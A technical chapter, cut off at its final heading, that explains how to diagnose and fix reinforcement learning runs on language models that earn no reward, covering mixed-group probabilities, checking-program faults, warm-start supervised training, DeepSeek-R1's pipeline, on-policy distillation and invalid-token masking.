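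A higher starting success rate does not always lead to better results from reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu compared five versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that differed only in the length of their supervised training. Before reinforcement learning, the longest-trained version had the highest pass@1, at 0.187, compared with 0.151 for the shortest-trained. But during reinforcement learning its pass@10 peaked at only 0.481, while the shortest-trained version reached 0.806. The versions had started with nearly the same pass@64, but their entropy differed, at 0.120 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the longest-trained and 0.227 for the shortest-trained. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a much higher success rate, all versions ended up with similar results. Aphale and Liu recommend using entropy to compare versions of the same model, but warn against applying their cutoffs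 to other models.

### When the checking program is at fault

Some zero scores are caused by errors in the checking program. Suppose the customer-message model always put a full stop after its answer, as in "Billing.", and the program accepted only an exact match with "Billing". Every output would score zero, and a one-line change to the program would fix it.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, reports a case on the school mathematics set GSM8K in which a trained model's reasoning filled the 512-token limit before it reached an answer. The extractor then picked up a number from the middle of the working, so the model looked broken. Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, switched off the long reasoning and accepted only answers inside an agreed box. The model then scored 90.5% on 200 questions, compared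 with 89.5% for the version before training, a difference well within sampling noise.

The faulty extractor had a parse rate of nearly 100% because it almost always found some number. A strict extractor has a lower parse rate but exposes unfinished answers. It should be strict only about where the answer appears, because 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, but a program that compares text would mark one of them wrong.

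The length limit can cause zero rewards even when the answer extractor works correctly. In Verma's first run on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every output. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of outputs were cut off, and the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

The extractor needs its own test on a few dozen handwritten responses, covering correct answers in several forms, wrong answers, and missing answers. After fixing the extractor, researchers can rescore the saved outputs without sampling new ones.

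### How often a group has mixed rewards

GRPO gets a signal from pass-or-fail rewards only if a group contains both successes and failures. If each of $G$ independent outputs succeeds with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success probability $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
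|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt with $p = 0.95$ gives mixed groups as often as one with $p = 0.05$. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Follow the Mixed Groups* that, with groups of eight, at least half are mixed when $p$ is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

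The chance of a mixed group has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If a model files every message under Billing and is right 25% of the time, the formula with $p = 0.25$ predicts that 90% of groups of eight will be mixed, but none will be, because $p$ is 1 for billing messages and 0 for all others. A count of the final answers is enough to show that the model always chooses Billing.

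Real training sets contain many prompts that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. On average, 44% of groups of eight attempts would carry no signal, as would 17% of groups of 64. For 11.2% of the problems, the 64 attempts were all right or all wrong, and Bay and Yearick assume that these problems would give no signal at any group size. That is slightly too pessimistic, since a model can fail 64 times even when $p$ is above zero.

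### What zero successes rule out

If a prompt's success probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$ after $n$ failures and no success:

$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. If all ten attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success probability is 26%. The bound falls to 9% after 32 failures, 2.3% after 128 and 0.03% after 10,000.

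Prime Intellect's *Training*, a documentation page for the company's training tools, gives a rule of thumb that a task is too hard if the model earns no reward in ten or more attempts. Ten attempts are too few to judge a single prompt. A prompt with $p = 0.1$ fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, yet more than half of its groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. Pooling prompts gives a better estimate of the average. No success in 6,400 outputs, 32 for each of 200 messages, puts the average success probability below about 0.05%, although the probability for any one message could still be as high as 9%.

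A single estimate is more convenient than an upper bound for ranking prompts. Duncun and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate, which equals $1/(2(f+1))$ after $f$ failures and no successes. It is 0.056 after eight failures and 0.015 after 32, whereas the observed success rate is 0 in both cases. But the estimate depends heavily on its starting assumption, and for the billing message it would still be about 150 times too high after 32 failures.

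Prompts with no observed success are common, and some are still useful. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 solutions to each problem in a mathematics training set. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every time on 46.6% of the problems and Qwen3-8B-Base on 25.8%. Each model was then trained with GRPO on only the problems it had failed. The larger model's average accuracy on four tests rose from 18.2% to 19.4% with groups of eight solutions and to 21.0% with groups of 16, so it probably solved some of those problems during training. The smaller model's average accuracy fell from 16.1% to 14.7% with groups of eight but rose to 17.7% with groups of 16.

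When the answer is a single token, one pass through the model gives the probability of every label, including the 0.0001 for Billing. Sampling 10,000 outputs would miss Billing 37% of the time. Rescaling the four label probabilities to sum to 1 also gives a rough estimate of how well the model would classify if it could only write labels, though its answer in prose may differ, as Wang and colleagues found. A single pass isn't enough when the model reasons before answering, because many different outputs can then lead to the right answer.

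### Starting success rates and training results

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by changing it. The task was to produce one exact sentence, the *Forrest Gump* line about a box of chocolates. The reward was 0 if the sentence was missing and 1 if it appeared alone, with a deduction for extra text.

The researchers started with three versions of each of four models. One was the original, and another was trained to avoid the target sentence. The third had supervised training on film quotes, with the target sentence making up 20% of the examples. They measured success on 10,000 samples before and after reinforcement learning.

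| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Trained on the sentence, before | Trained on the sentence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

All four versions trained to avoid the sentence started and finished at 0%. The original Qwen2-7B's reward stayed flat for about 40 steps, then rose sharply. Clay and colleagues say the original Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, although its success rate rose about twentyfold.

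The original models differ in size and family as well as in starting probability, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of starting probability. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model started at 0% and learned nothing. Comparing different starting probabilities within each model gives stronger evidence. For example, Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% when it started at 14.04%, but only 10.0% when it started at 0.48%.

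The same study repeated the test on a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and rewarding only a correct final answer. The success rate rose from 26.6% to 85.9% for the version trained on the solution and from 3.92% to 10.2% for the original model, and it stayed at 0% for the suppressed version. Each rate comes from 128 samples, so the original model went from about five successes to 13, and part of that gain could be chance.

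These results don't support a minimum starting rate for learning. The model that started at 3.52% on the sentence reached 99.9%, while the model that started at 3.92% on the mathematics problem reached only 10.2%. The models and tasks differ, and a long solution spreads the credit for one correct answer over many tokens, but the study doesn't establish which difference mattered. The same starting model did learn to solve the mathematics problem when it received credit for intermediate steps.

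Aphale and Liu use 0.083 as a warning level for groups of eight, because below it most groups provide no signal. Qwen2-7B started well below that level and still learned the sentence. At $p = 0.0352$, about a quarter of groups of eight would be mixed, which can be enough if each update draws on many groups.

### The coverage principle

Clay and colleagues present their results as support for the coverage principle, an idea from theoretical work on pre-training. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigate why a model that predicts text better doesn't always do better after further training. They argue that average prediction error can hide how little probability a model gives to rare but good responses.

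They compare the starting model $\hat\pi$ with a policy $\pi$ that does the task well, and define the coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the good policy's responses that are at least $N$ times less likely under the starting model than under the good policy. Lower is better. If the good policy always answers the billing message with the right label, that answer is 1/0.0001, or 10,000, times less likely under the starting model, so the message counts as uncovered for every $N$ up to 10,000.

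Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they report only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Clay and colleagues' results fit that view for sparse rewards, but they come from one sentence and one mathematics problem.

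The principle is that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, as long as the training text includes good responses to the task. But in a graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse while the average error was still falling, so the version of a model with the lowest error may not be the best one to start from.

Coverage usually can't be measured, because nobody knows the good policy's probabilities. Pass@k is the practical substitute.

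### A run with no reward for 156 steps

Verma skipped this test in a first serious attempt at reinforcement learning. The task was far beyond the base model, and every output in every group was wrong. Because the reward was pass-or-fail, it stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. When Verma switched to an easier starting task and raised the difficulty gradually, the model began to learn with the same setup.

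Verma now checks for mixed groups before launching a run and decides in advance when to stop it. The test results can help set that stopping point. Suppose that, based on the test results, we expect 1% of groups to be mixed, and each step uses 64 prompts. Ten steps without a mixed group would then happen by chance about once in 600 runs, so something is probably wrong with the setup. A stricter rule can stop a run that is working. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because 70% of its steps had zero reward, but it was learning steadily from the other steps.

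An average reward above zero can hide the same problem if part of the reward is for format. Verma describes runs in which the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. The test should therefore record correctness separately from format.

### Choosing a first remedy

Faults in the length limit and the checking program are the easiest to fix, so it makes sense to fix them first. If the model still never succeeds, some evidence suggests that adding easier tasks can help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) used a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Adding easier examples got training started, but graded rewards, incentives for varied outputs and finer credit assignment did not.

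For the customer-message model, the first thing to fix is the answer format.

| What the test shows | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most outputs hit the length limit | Limit too low, or looping text | Read the outputs; raise the limit if they are not loops |
| Correct answers score zero | Checking program | Repair the extractor and rescore the saved outputs |
| Prose where a label should be | Answer format | Check the chat template, then restrict the output or add a short supervised phase |
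| The same valid label for every message | Collapsed answers | Supervised training on a balanced set of labelled examples |
| Readable answers, but no success on any prompt | Task too hard | Add easier tasks or demonstrations |
| Partly correct answers, but very few full successes | Reward too sparse | Give credit for partial success |
| Mixed groups on some prompts, only failures on others | Uneven difficulty | Start with the mixed prompts and retest the rest later |
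| Nearly every output correct | Task too easy | Use harder prompts |

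## Starting with a short phase of supervised training

The customer-message model writes prose where the task needs a label. Supervised training on a few labelled examples can correct that before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers call this phase a warm start, although some papers call its data "cold-start" examples. The phase only has to make good outputs common enough for the reward to reinforce them, so it can be much shorter than supervised training meant to produce a finished model.

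For the billing message, training on the labelled example raises $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.5 nearly 1,000 times as fast as the exact reward gradient does. Once the model succeeds half the time, the two methods are almost equally fast. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 takes 102.6 units of training time with the example and 108.2 with the reward.

### Experiments with a warm start

Razin and colleagues tried a warm start on the three datasets where small reward variation was most common. The table gives average rewards on the training prompts. (The results for reinforcement learning alone come from a separate set of runs, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.)

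| Dataset | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.101 | 0.493 | 0.537 |
| ToTTo | 0.095 | 0.305 | 0.342 |
| CommonGen | 0.164 | 0.224 | 0.265 |

On NarrativeQA, the final reward was 0.537 with the warm start and 0.101 without it, but supervised training alone had already reached 0.493. On held-out NarrativeQA questions, reinforcement learning raised the reward only from 0.537 to 0.544. On held-out ToTTo tables, the reward fell from 0.443 to 0.439.

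A second experiment gives better evidence that reinforcement learning improves the model after a warm start. The researchers cut the supervised phase to 1% of the labelled NarrativeQA inputs and 40% of the usual steps. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 96% of the reward it got with the full supervised phase. It had started reinforcement learning with a noticeably lower reward than the fully trained version, so reinforcement learning closed most of the gap. The shortened phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no variation in reward.

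### Why other settings did not help

Razin and colleagues also tried three remedies that need fewer resources on NarrativeQA: a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy to the objective to favour spread-out probabilities. They tested three values of each, and all nine runs ended with a lower training reward than the default settings, which reached 0.101. The best results were 0.053 for learning rate, 0.077 for temperature and 0.080 for the entropy bonus.

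A higher learning rate leaves the prompts with little reward variation outweighed by the rest, which now push the model too hard.

A higher temperature makes outputs more varied, but it raises the probability of every unlikely token, not just the right one. Suppose the customer-message model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Certainly" 0.2, spreads 1% evenly over 100,000 tokens that make no sense as an answer, and divides nearly all the rest among 50 other openings. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of "Billing" rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0003, while the total probability of the nonsense tokens rises from 1% to about 88%. An entropy bonus has the same problem, because it rewards spreading probability to any token.

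### Choosing the examples

The test of the starting model shows what the model needs to learn from the examples. If few outputs parse but those that do are often right, it mainly needs to learn the format. If outputs parse but are rarely right, the examples also have to show how to do the task.

Whether reinforcement learning works can depend on the model's output format alone. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the model must combine four card values into an equation that equals 24. Every run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program couldn't retrieve an answer to reward. Supervised training stabilised the output format, and reinforcement learning then improved the model.

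Examples can teach a format even when their content is wrong. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which training on ten worked solutions with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning scores, which suggests that the model imitated their form. The survey also cites studies in which supervised training increased the number of problems a model could solve at all, as measured by pass@k, so it can teach content too.

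For the customer-message model there is no reason to separate the two, since the model learns both from a correct label. The examples should cover the four labels equally, or the model may learn to favour the most common one. They should also include the end marker, so that the model learns to stop. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, found that a supervised phase can do very little to correct a failure to stop. Llama2-7B-Chat wrote one-sentence news summaries that were 44.7 words too long on average, and after one pass of supervised training they were still 42 words too long. Cutting each output at the first line break removed the excess.

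Longer tasks allow more choice in which solutions to train on. Yu and colleagues report that solutions paraphrased by a language model can work better than ones people wrote, even when the paraphrases contain errors, perhaps because the paraphrases are closer to what the trained model would write itself. Small models may struggle to learn from very long solutions. But Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that training on only the shortest solutions, though it raised scores quickly during the supervised phase, often led to worse results after reinforcement learning than training on solutions of mixed length.

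### How many examples to use

Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough for reasoning tasks. This probably depends on similar problems having appeared in pre-training, so that the examples bring out an ability the model already has. Repeating examples can also be better than collecting more. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes through half the examples worked better than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

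For four labels, 20 varied messages per label would be a sensible first attempt. If the model still writes prose after a few passes, more examples are easy to add.

### When to stop

The supervised phase can stop once rewards vary among outputs sampled for the same message. One way to check is to save the model every few updates, sample eight outputs for each of 100 messages outside the training examples, and count the groups of eight that contain both successes and failures.

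Suppose 90% of the outputs are now labels, but only a quarter of those labels are right, so the success probability is 0.225. If the model picks its label at random each time, 87% of groups of eight will be mixed. If it always gives the same label for a particular message, only about 14% will be mixed, because three-quarters of the messages never produce a success. The share of mixed groups therefore has to be measured on actual groups, not calculated from the success probability alone. Stopping at the first saved version with at least half its groups mixed is a reasonable rule, though the exact cutoff is a matter of judgement.

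Training beyond this point often improves the model's score but makes the model a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after supervised training explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four supervised passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Supervised training greatly improved Qwen3's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterward.

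The loss on held-out examples and pass@k at a large $k$ predicted the final score better. Kang and colleagues recommend discarding any version that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.

Loss of variety in a model's outputs is a likely reason that long supervised training can make later reinforcement learning less effective. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and after 32 supervised passes through mathematics data. The extra 30 passes raised its pass@1 on a mathematics test only from 15.2% to 15.8%, but cut its entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. The model trained for 32 passes then gained much less from reinforcement learning, and its parameters moved less despite larger gradients.

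The same study describes a way to repair a model that has had too much supervised training. The method averages each parameter with its value in the base model, typically with equal weights, and then resets the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their base values. This consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning, but stopping supervised training earlier makes the repair unnecessary.

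Aphale and Liu found that two simpler repairs failed on their most heavily trained Qwen model: a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, and label smoothing, which gives a little of the target probability to other tokens during supervised training. The harm from long supervised training may be smaller than it appears from their headline scores, which were peaks measured during training with 20 samples per problem. In a separate test with 128 samples per problem, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 0.597 for the version with the shortest supervised training and 0.553 for the one with the longest. Both scores were lower than before reinforcement learning, when they were 0.663 and 0.700.

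Other work supports stopping supervised training early but does not show exactly when. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which describes a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless-signal mathematics, reports noticeably worse accuracy when reinforcement learning started from the final supervised version than from an intermediate one. The choice of supervised loss also matters. *PriFT* (2026) compared several losses and found that one called DFT produced a stronger model than standard supervised training, but that this model gained less from reinforcement learning afterwards.

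### When a warm start is unnecessary

A model whose rewards already vary may not need a supervised phase. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, calls the phase essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough good samples. The evidence is mixed for stronger models. Yu and colleagues cite work on image-reading models, where supervised training helped later reinforcement learning mainly when the base model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. They also cite a 2026 study that traced some of the apparent advantages of newer combined methods to bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, plain supervised training followed by reinforcement learning did best.

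The best-known run without a warm start is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and rewarded only correct final answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. The model's success rate on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This result is compatible with the failures of Chu and colleagues' runs, because DeepSeek's base model already solved 15.6% of the competition problems, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. Its pre-training data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages that contained answers written by other AI models.

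### How DeepSeek added a supervised phase

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. The model also did poorly at writing and general questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model, starting with supervised fine-tuning on thousands of cold-start examples.

To build the supervised training data, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from R1-Zero at temperature 1 and kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format. Automatic rules removed repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote the rest using these as examples, and people checked the results.

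The table covers the rest of the model's training. IF-Eval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions, such as a length limit.

| Version | Most recent stage of training | IF-Eval (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start examples | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 |
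| R1 Dev3 | Supervised training on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 83.3 | 79.8 |

Supervised training on a few thousand filtered solutions raised the AIME score from the base model's 15.6% to Dev1's 59.0%. Dev1 still scored lower than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek describes as a partial loss of reasoning ability and blames on the small number of cold-start examples, but Dev1 had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap, even with an added reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in DeepSeek's tests.

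The cold-start examples were mainly a product decision, because R1-Zero could already learn from its reward without them. If a model can't learn from its reward, the same recipe needs another source of successful outputs.

### Making examples without written answers

If the checking program for the customer messages compares each answer with a stored label, the company already has its supervised examples. Such examples are missing for longer tasks where a program can check the final answer but nobody has written out the solution.

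A few worked examples in the prompt can produce the first successes. The training program samples answers to this prompt, keeps those that pass the check, and trains the model on them with the worked examples removed from the prompt. The model learns to succeed without the examples. If the worked examples raise the success probability from 0.0001 to 0.3, finding one correct answer takes about three samples on average, down from 10,000.

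For simple arithmetic, DeepSeek prompted an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, with two short worked solutions to get concise, well-structured answers. A stronger model can supply solutions to harder problems in the same way, if its terms of use allow this.

Filtering favours easy problems, because those produce the most correct answers. Keeping at most two or three answers per problem limits the imbalance. A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, so someone should read a sample of the answers that pass. If the model only needs to learn the format, the filter can accept every answer that parses, whether or not it is correct.

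### Copied style and weak transfer

In supervised training, a model learns the style of the examples as well as their content. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1, after training on the rewritten examples, more often wrote "I". DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mostly reflects the company's design choices, not human-like intelligence, and could lead users to trust the model too much.

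A model may also learn the examples' particular rules too rigidly. In a street-navigation task, Chu and colleagues trained a model to give directions as compass points, then tested it with instructions to use "left" and "right" instead. The starting version chose the right action 80.8% of the time under the new rule. Further reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 91.8%, while supervised training from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance on unseen rules after too much supervised training.

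*MEM1* (2025) reports a similar gap for an agent that answers several questions in one task. The reinforcement learning version trained on tasks with two questions, and the supervised version trained on tasks with one, two and three. On tasks with six questions, the reinforcement learning version averaged 1.63 exactly right answers of the six, and the supervised version averaged 0.088.

Other studies attribute supervised training's poor generalization more to the training data than to the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) finds that ordinary supervised training can match or beat reinforcement learning on new variants of a task if the data is suitable. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves for a simple, shallow model that supervised training generalizes to new problems when the solution methods those problems require are common enough in the training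 data. Reinforcement learning generalizes in that model without this condition.

Variety is therefore useful even in a small set of examples. If every customer-message example lists the same four labels in the same order, the model may keep answering "Returns" after the company renames that label "Refunds". Changing the names and order of the labels in some of the instructions, and the answers to match, teaches the model to use the labels listed in the instructions.

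### On-policy distillation

A fixed set of examples shows the model only good answers, not how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having a stronger model, the teacher, score text that the trained model, the student, has written itself. In a common version, each token $y_t$ that follows the text so far, $s_t$, gets the score

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

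where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The score is negative if the teacher considers the token less likely than the student does. If the student begins with "Sure" at probability 0.6 and the teacher gives that token 0.001, its score is −6.4. A long answer receives a separate score for every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives the whole answer a single number.

This version is still slow when the student almost never samples the right token, because the score applies only to tokens the student samples. In the two-outcome model, suppose the teacher gives Billing a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0001. The expected gradient is about 0.0011, 11 times the plain reward gradient but nearly 900 times smaller than the gradient from a labelled example.

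The training program can avoid this by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities over all tokens at each position, treating each token as a partly correct label. The gradient for the billing message is then the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, or about 0.9. Otherwise, the program can first train the student on the teacher's answers in a short supervised phase.

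On-policy distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning. Verma cites the developers of Qwen, who used it to reach a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation. The method requires access to the teacher's token probabilities, and is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens. Verma turned to it after a 14-billion-parameter model failed to learn to fix bugs in whole code repositories, and advises checking how well the teacher does the task before training.

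## Blocking invalid tokens during sampling

A warm start needs labelled examples, while a mask needs only a list of valid tokens. At each step, the sampling program sets the probability of every token outside the list to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1:

$$\pi^M(v \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(v \mid s)/Z(s) & \text{if } v \in M(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{u \in M(s)} \pi(u \mid s)$$

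Here $M(s)$ is the set of tokens allowed after the text $s$, and $Z(s)$ is the total probability the model gives them. In practice, the program replaces the logits of the blocked tokens with a large negative number and then applies the softmax.

For the billing message, the mask allows the four labels as the first token and only the end marker after that. $Z$ is 0.0004, so the probability of Billing rises from 0.0001 to $0.0001/0.0004 = 0.25$. A group of eight outputs then has mixed rewards about 90% of the time, up from about 0.08%. The exact reward gradient, $p(1-p)$, rises from 0.0001 to 0.1875.

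The mask can't correct a model that prefers the wrong label, because it leaves the ratios between the allowed tokens unchanged. Suppose the masked model assigns probability 0.97 to Delivery, which is wrong, and 0.01 to each of the other labels. The success probability is then 0.01, and only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain both correct and incorrect labels.

Raising the temperature is more useful with the mask than without it, because without the mask it moved most of the probability to nonsense tokens. With only four tokens available, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of Delivery to 0.77 and raises that of Billing to 0.08, so about 48% of groups are mixed. A few labelled examples would also work.

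### What happens to the blocked logits

A mask also changes the gradient. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions whose logits are all 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient is +0.75 for that action's logit and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask blocks the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the gradient becomes +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third logit gets no gradient because the mask replaces it with a constant, so its original value has no effect on the masked probabilities.

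Huang and Ontañón prove that this is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, derive how it relates to the gradient without a mask. In the notation used here, and with the set of allowed tokens held fixed,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi^M(v \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(v \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log Z(s)$$

The first term on the right makes token $v$ more likely in the usual way. The second cancels the part of this update that would raise the total probability of the allowed tokens. Training with the mask therefore shifts probability between labels but does not directly shift it from prose to labels.

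The model may therefore still write prose once the mask is removed. Suppose the four labels start out equally likely and training raises the masked probability of Billing from 0.25 to 0.99. If the logits are the trained parameters, this raises Billing's logit by 4.27 and lowers each of the other labels' logits by 1.42. Without the mask, the probability of Billing is still only about 0.7%, and the model writes prose more than 99% of the time.

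A real network computes all its logits from the same internal layers, so an update that changes the label logits also changes the logit of "Sure". This side effect could help or hurt, and the masked objective doesn't control it.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game in which the agent has to harvest resources. To act, the agent first selects a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions hold a unit it can use, so a random choice is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

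The researchers trained agents from scratch with PPO for 500,000 steps. Some agents had a mask that blocked invalid choices of unit and attack target. Others had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for every invalid action. The table gives the average return per game over four runs, with the unmasked agents shown at the best of the four penalties for each map. The researchers counted the task as solved at a return of 40.

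| Map | Valid unit by random choice | Best penalty | Mask | Trained with mask, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 2.0% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.35% | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a well-chosen penalty worked as well as the mask. On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid units but harvested almost nothing, because a penalty doesn't identify the right choice. A large penalty can also discourage an agent from trying anything new, and the penalty of 1 failed even on the 4×4 map. The masked agents found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map.

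The last column suggests that agents trained with a mask can keep useful behaviour after it is removed. On the 24×24 map, the agents selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps, but still earned 17.4 points. They chose valid units far more often than a random player would. Part of this preference could come directly from the masked gradient, which raises the logit of a rewarded unit above those of the blocked units, as it did for Billing.

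The customer-message model is likely to do worse without its mask. The game discards an invalid action and lets the agent try again at the next step, but an answer that opens with "Sure" has already failed. The game agents also started untrained, with no strong bias toward invalid units, while conversational training has made the language model more likely to write prose.

### Earlier masks for text generation

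Researchers first restricted vocabularies in reinforcement learning fine-tuning mainly to save time and memory. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018) did this for translation and image captioning in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, with full vocabularies of about 4,500 to 71,000 words. A separate small network took each input and predicted up to 1,000 words that might appear in its translation or caption. The main model then used only those words during supervised training, reinforcement learning and testing.

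On the largest translation dataset, one pass of reinforcement learning took 231 minutes with the small vocabularies and 636 with the full one. The small vocabularies also cut memory use by more than half. Translation quality hardly changed, although on most datasets about 5% of the words in the reference sentences were missing from the predicted list of 1,000. The small vocabularies helped more when the model had less supervised training beforehand, but such models scored very low with either vocabulary.

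Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, derive the mask from the model's own probabilities. Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO) adds a top-p mask to PPO. The mask keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$ and blocks the rest. (This $p$ is a setting, not the success probability.) NLPO computes the mask from a copy of the policy that it refreshes only periodically. This also stops the policy from changing too quickly.

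In a test on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, NLPO at $p = 0.9$ had a slightly higher sentiment score than ordinary PPO (0.611 against 0.602). Stricter masks did worse, with 0.588 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.579 at $p = 0.1$. Although NLPO generally beat PPO across the seven tasks in the GRUE benchmark, PPO scored slightly higher on film reviews after a supervised phase (0.626 against 0.620).

A top-p mask would make the customer-message problem worse. "Sure" and "Certainly" together have a probability of 0.8, and a few more openings bring the total above 0.9, so the mask would block all four labels. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that the mask eliminates the wrong tokens if the starting model knows little about the task. A mask built from the task's rules doesn't have this weakness.

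### Using the same mask in the training step

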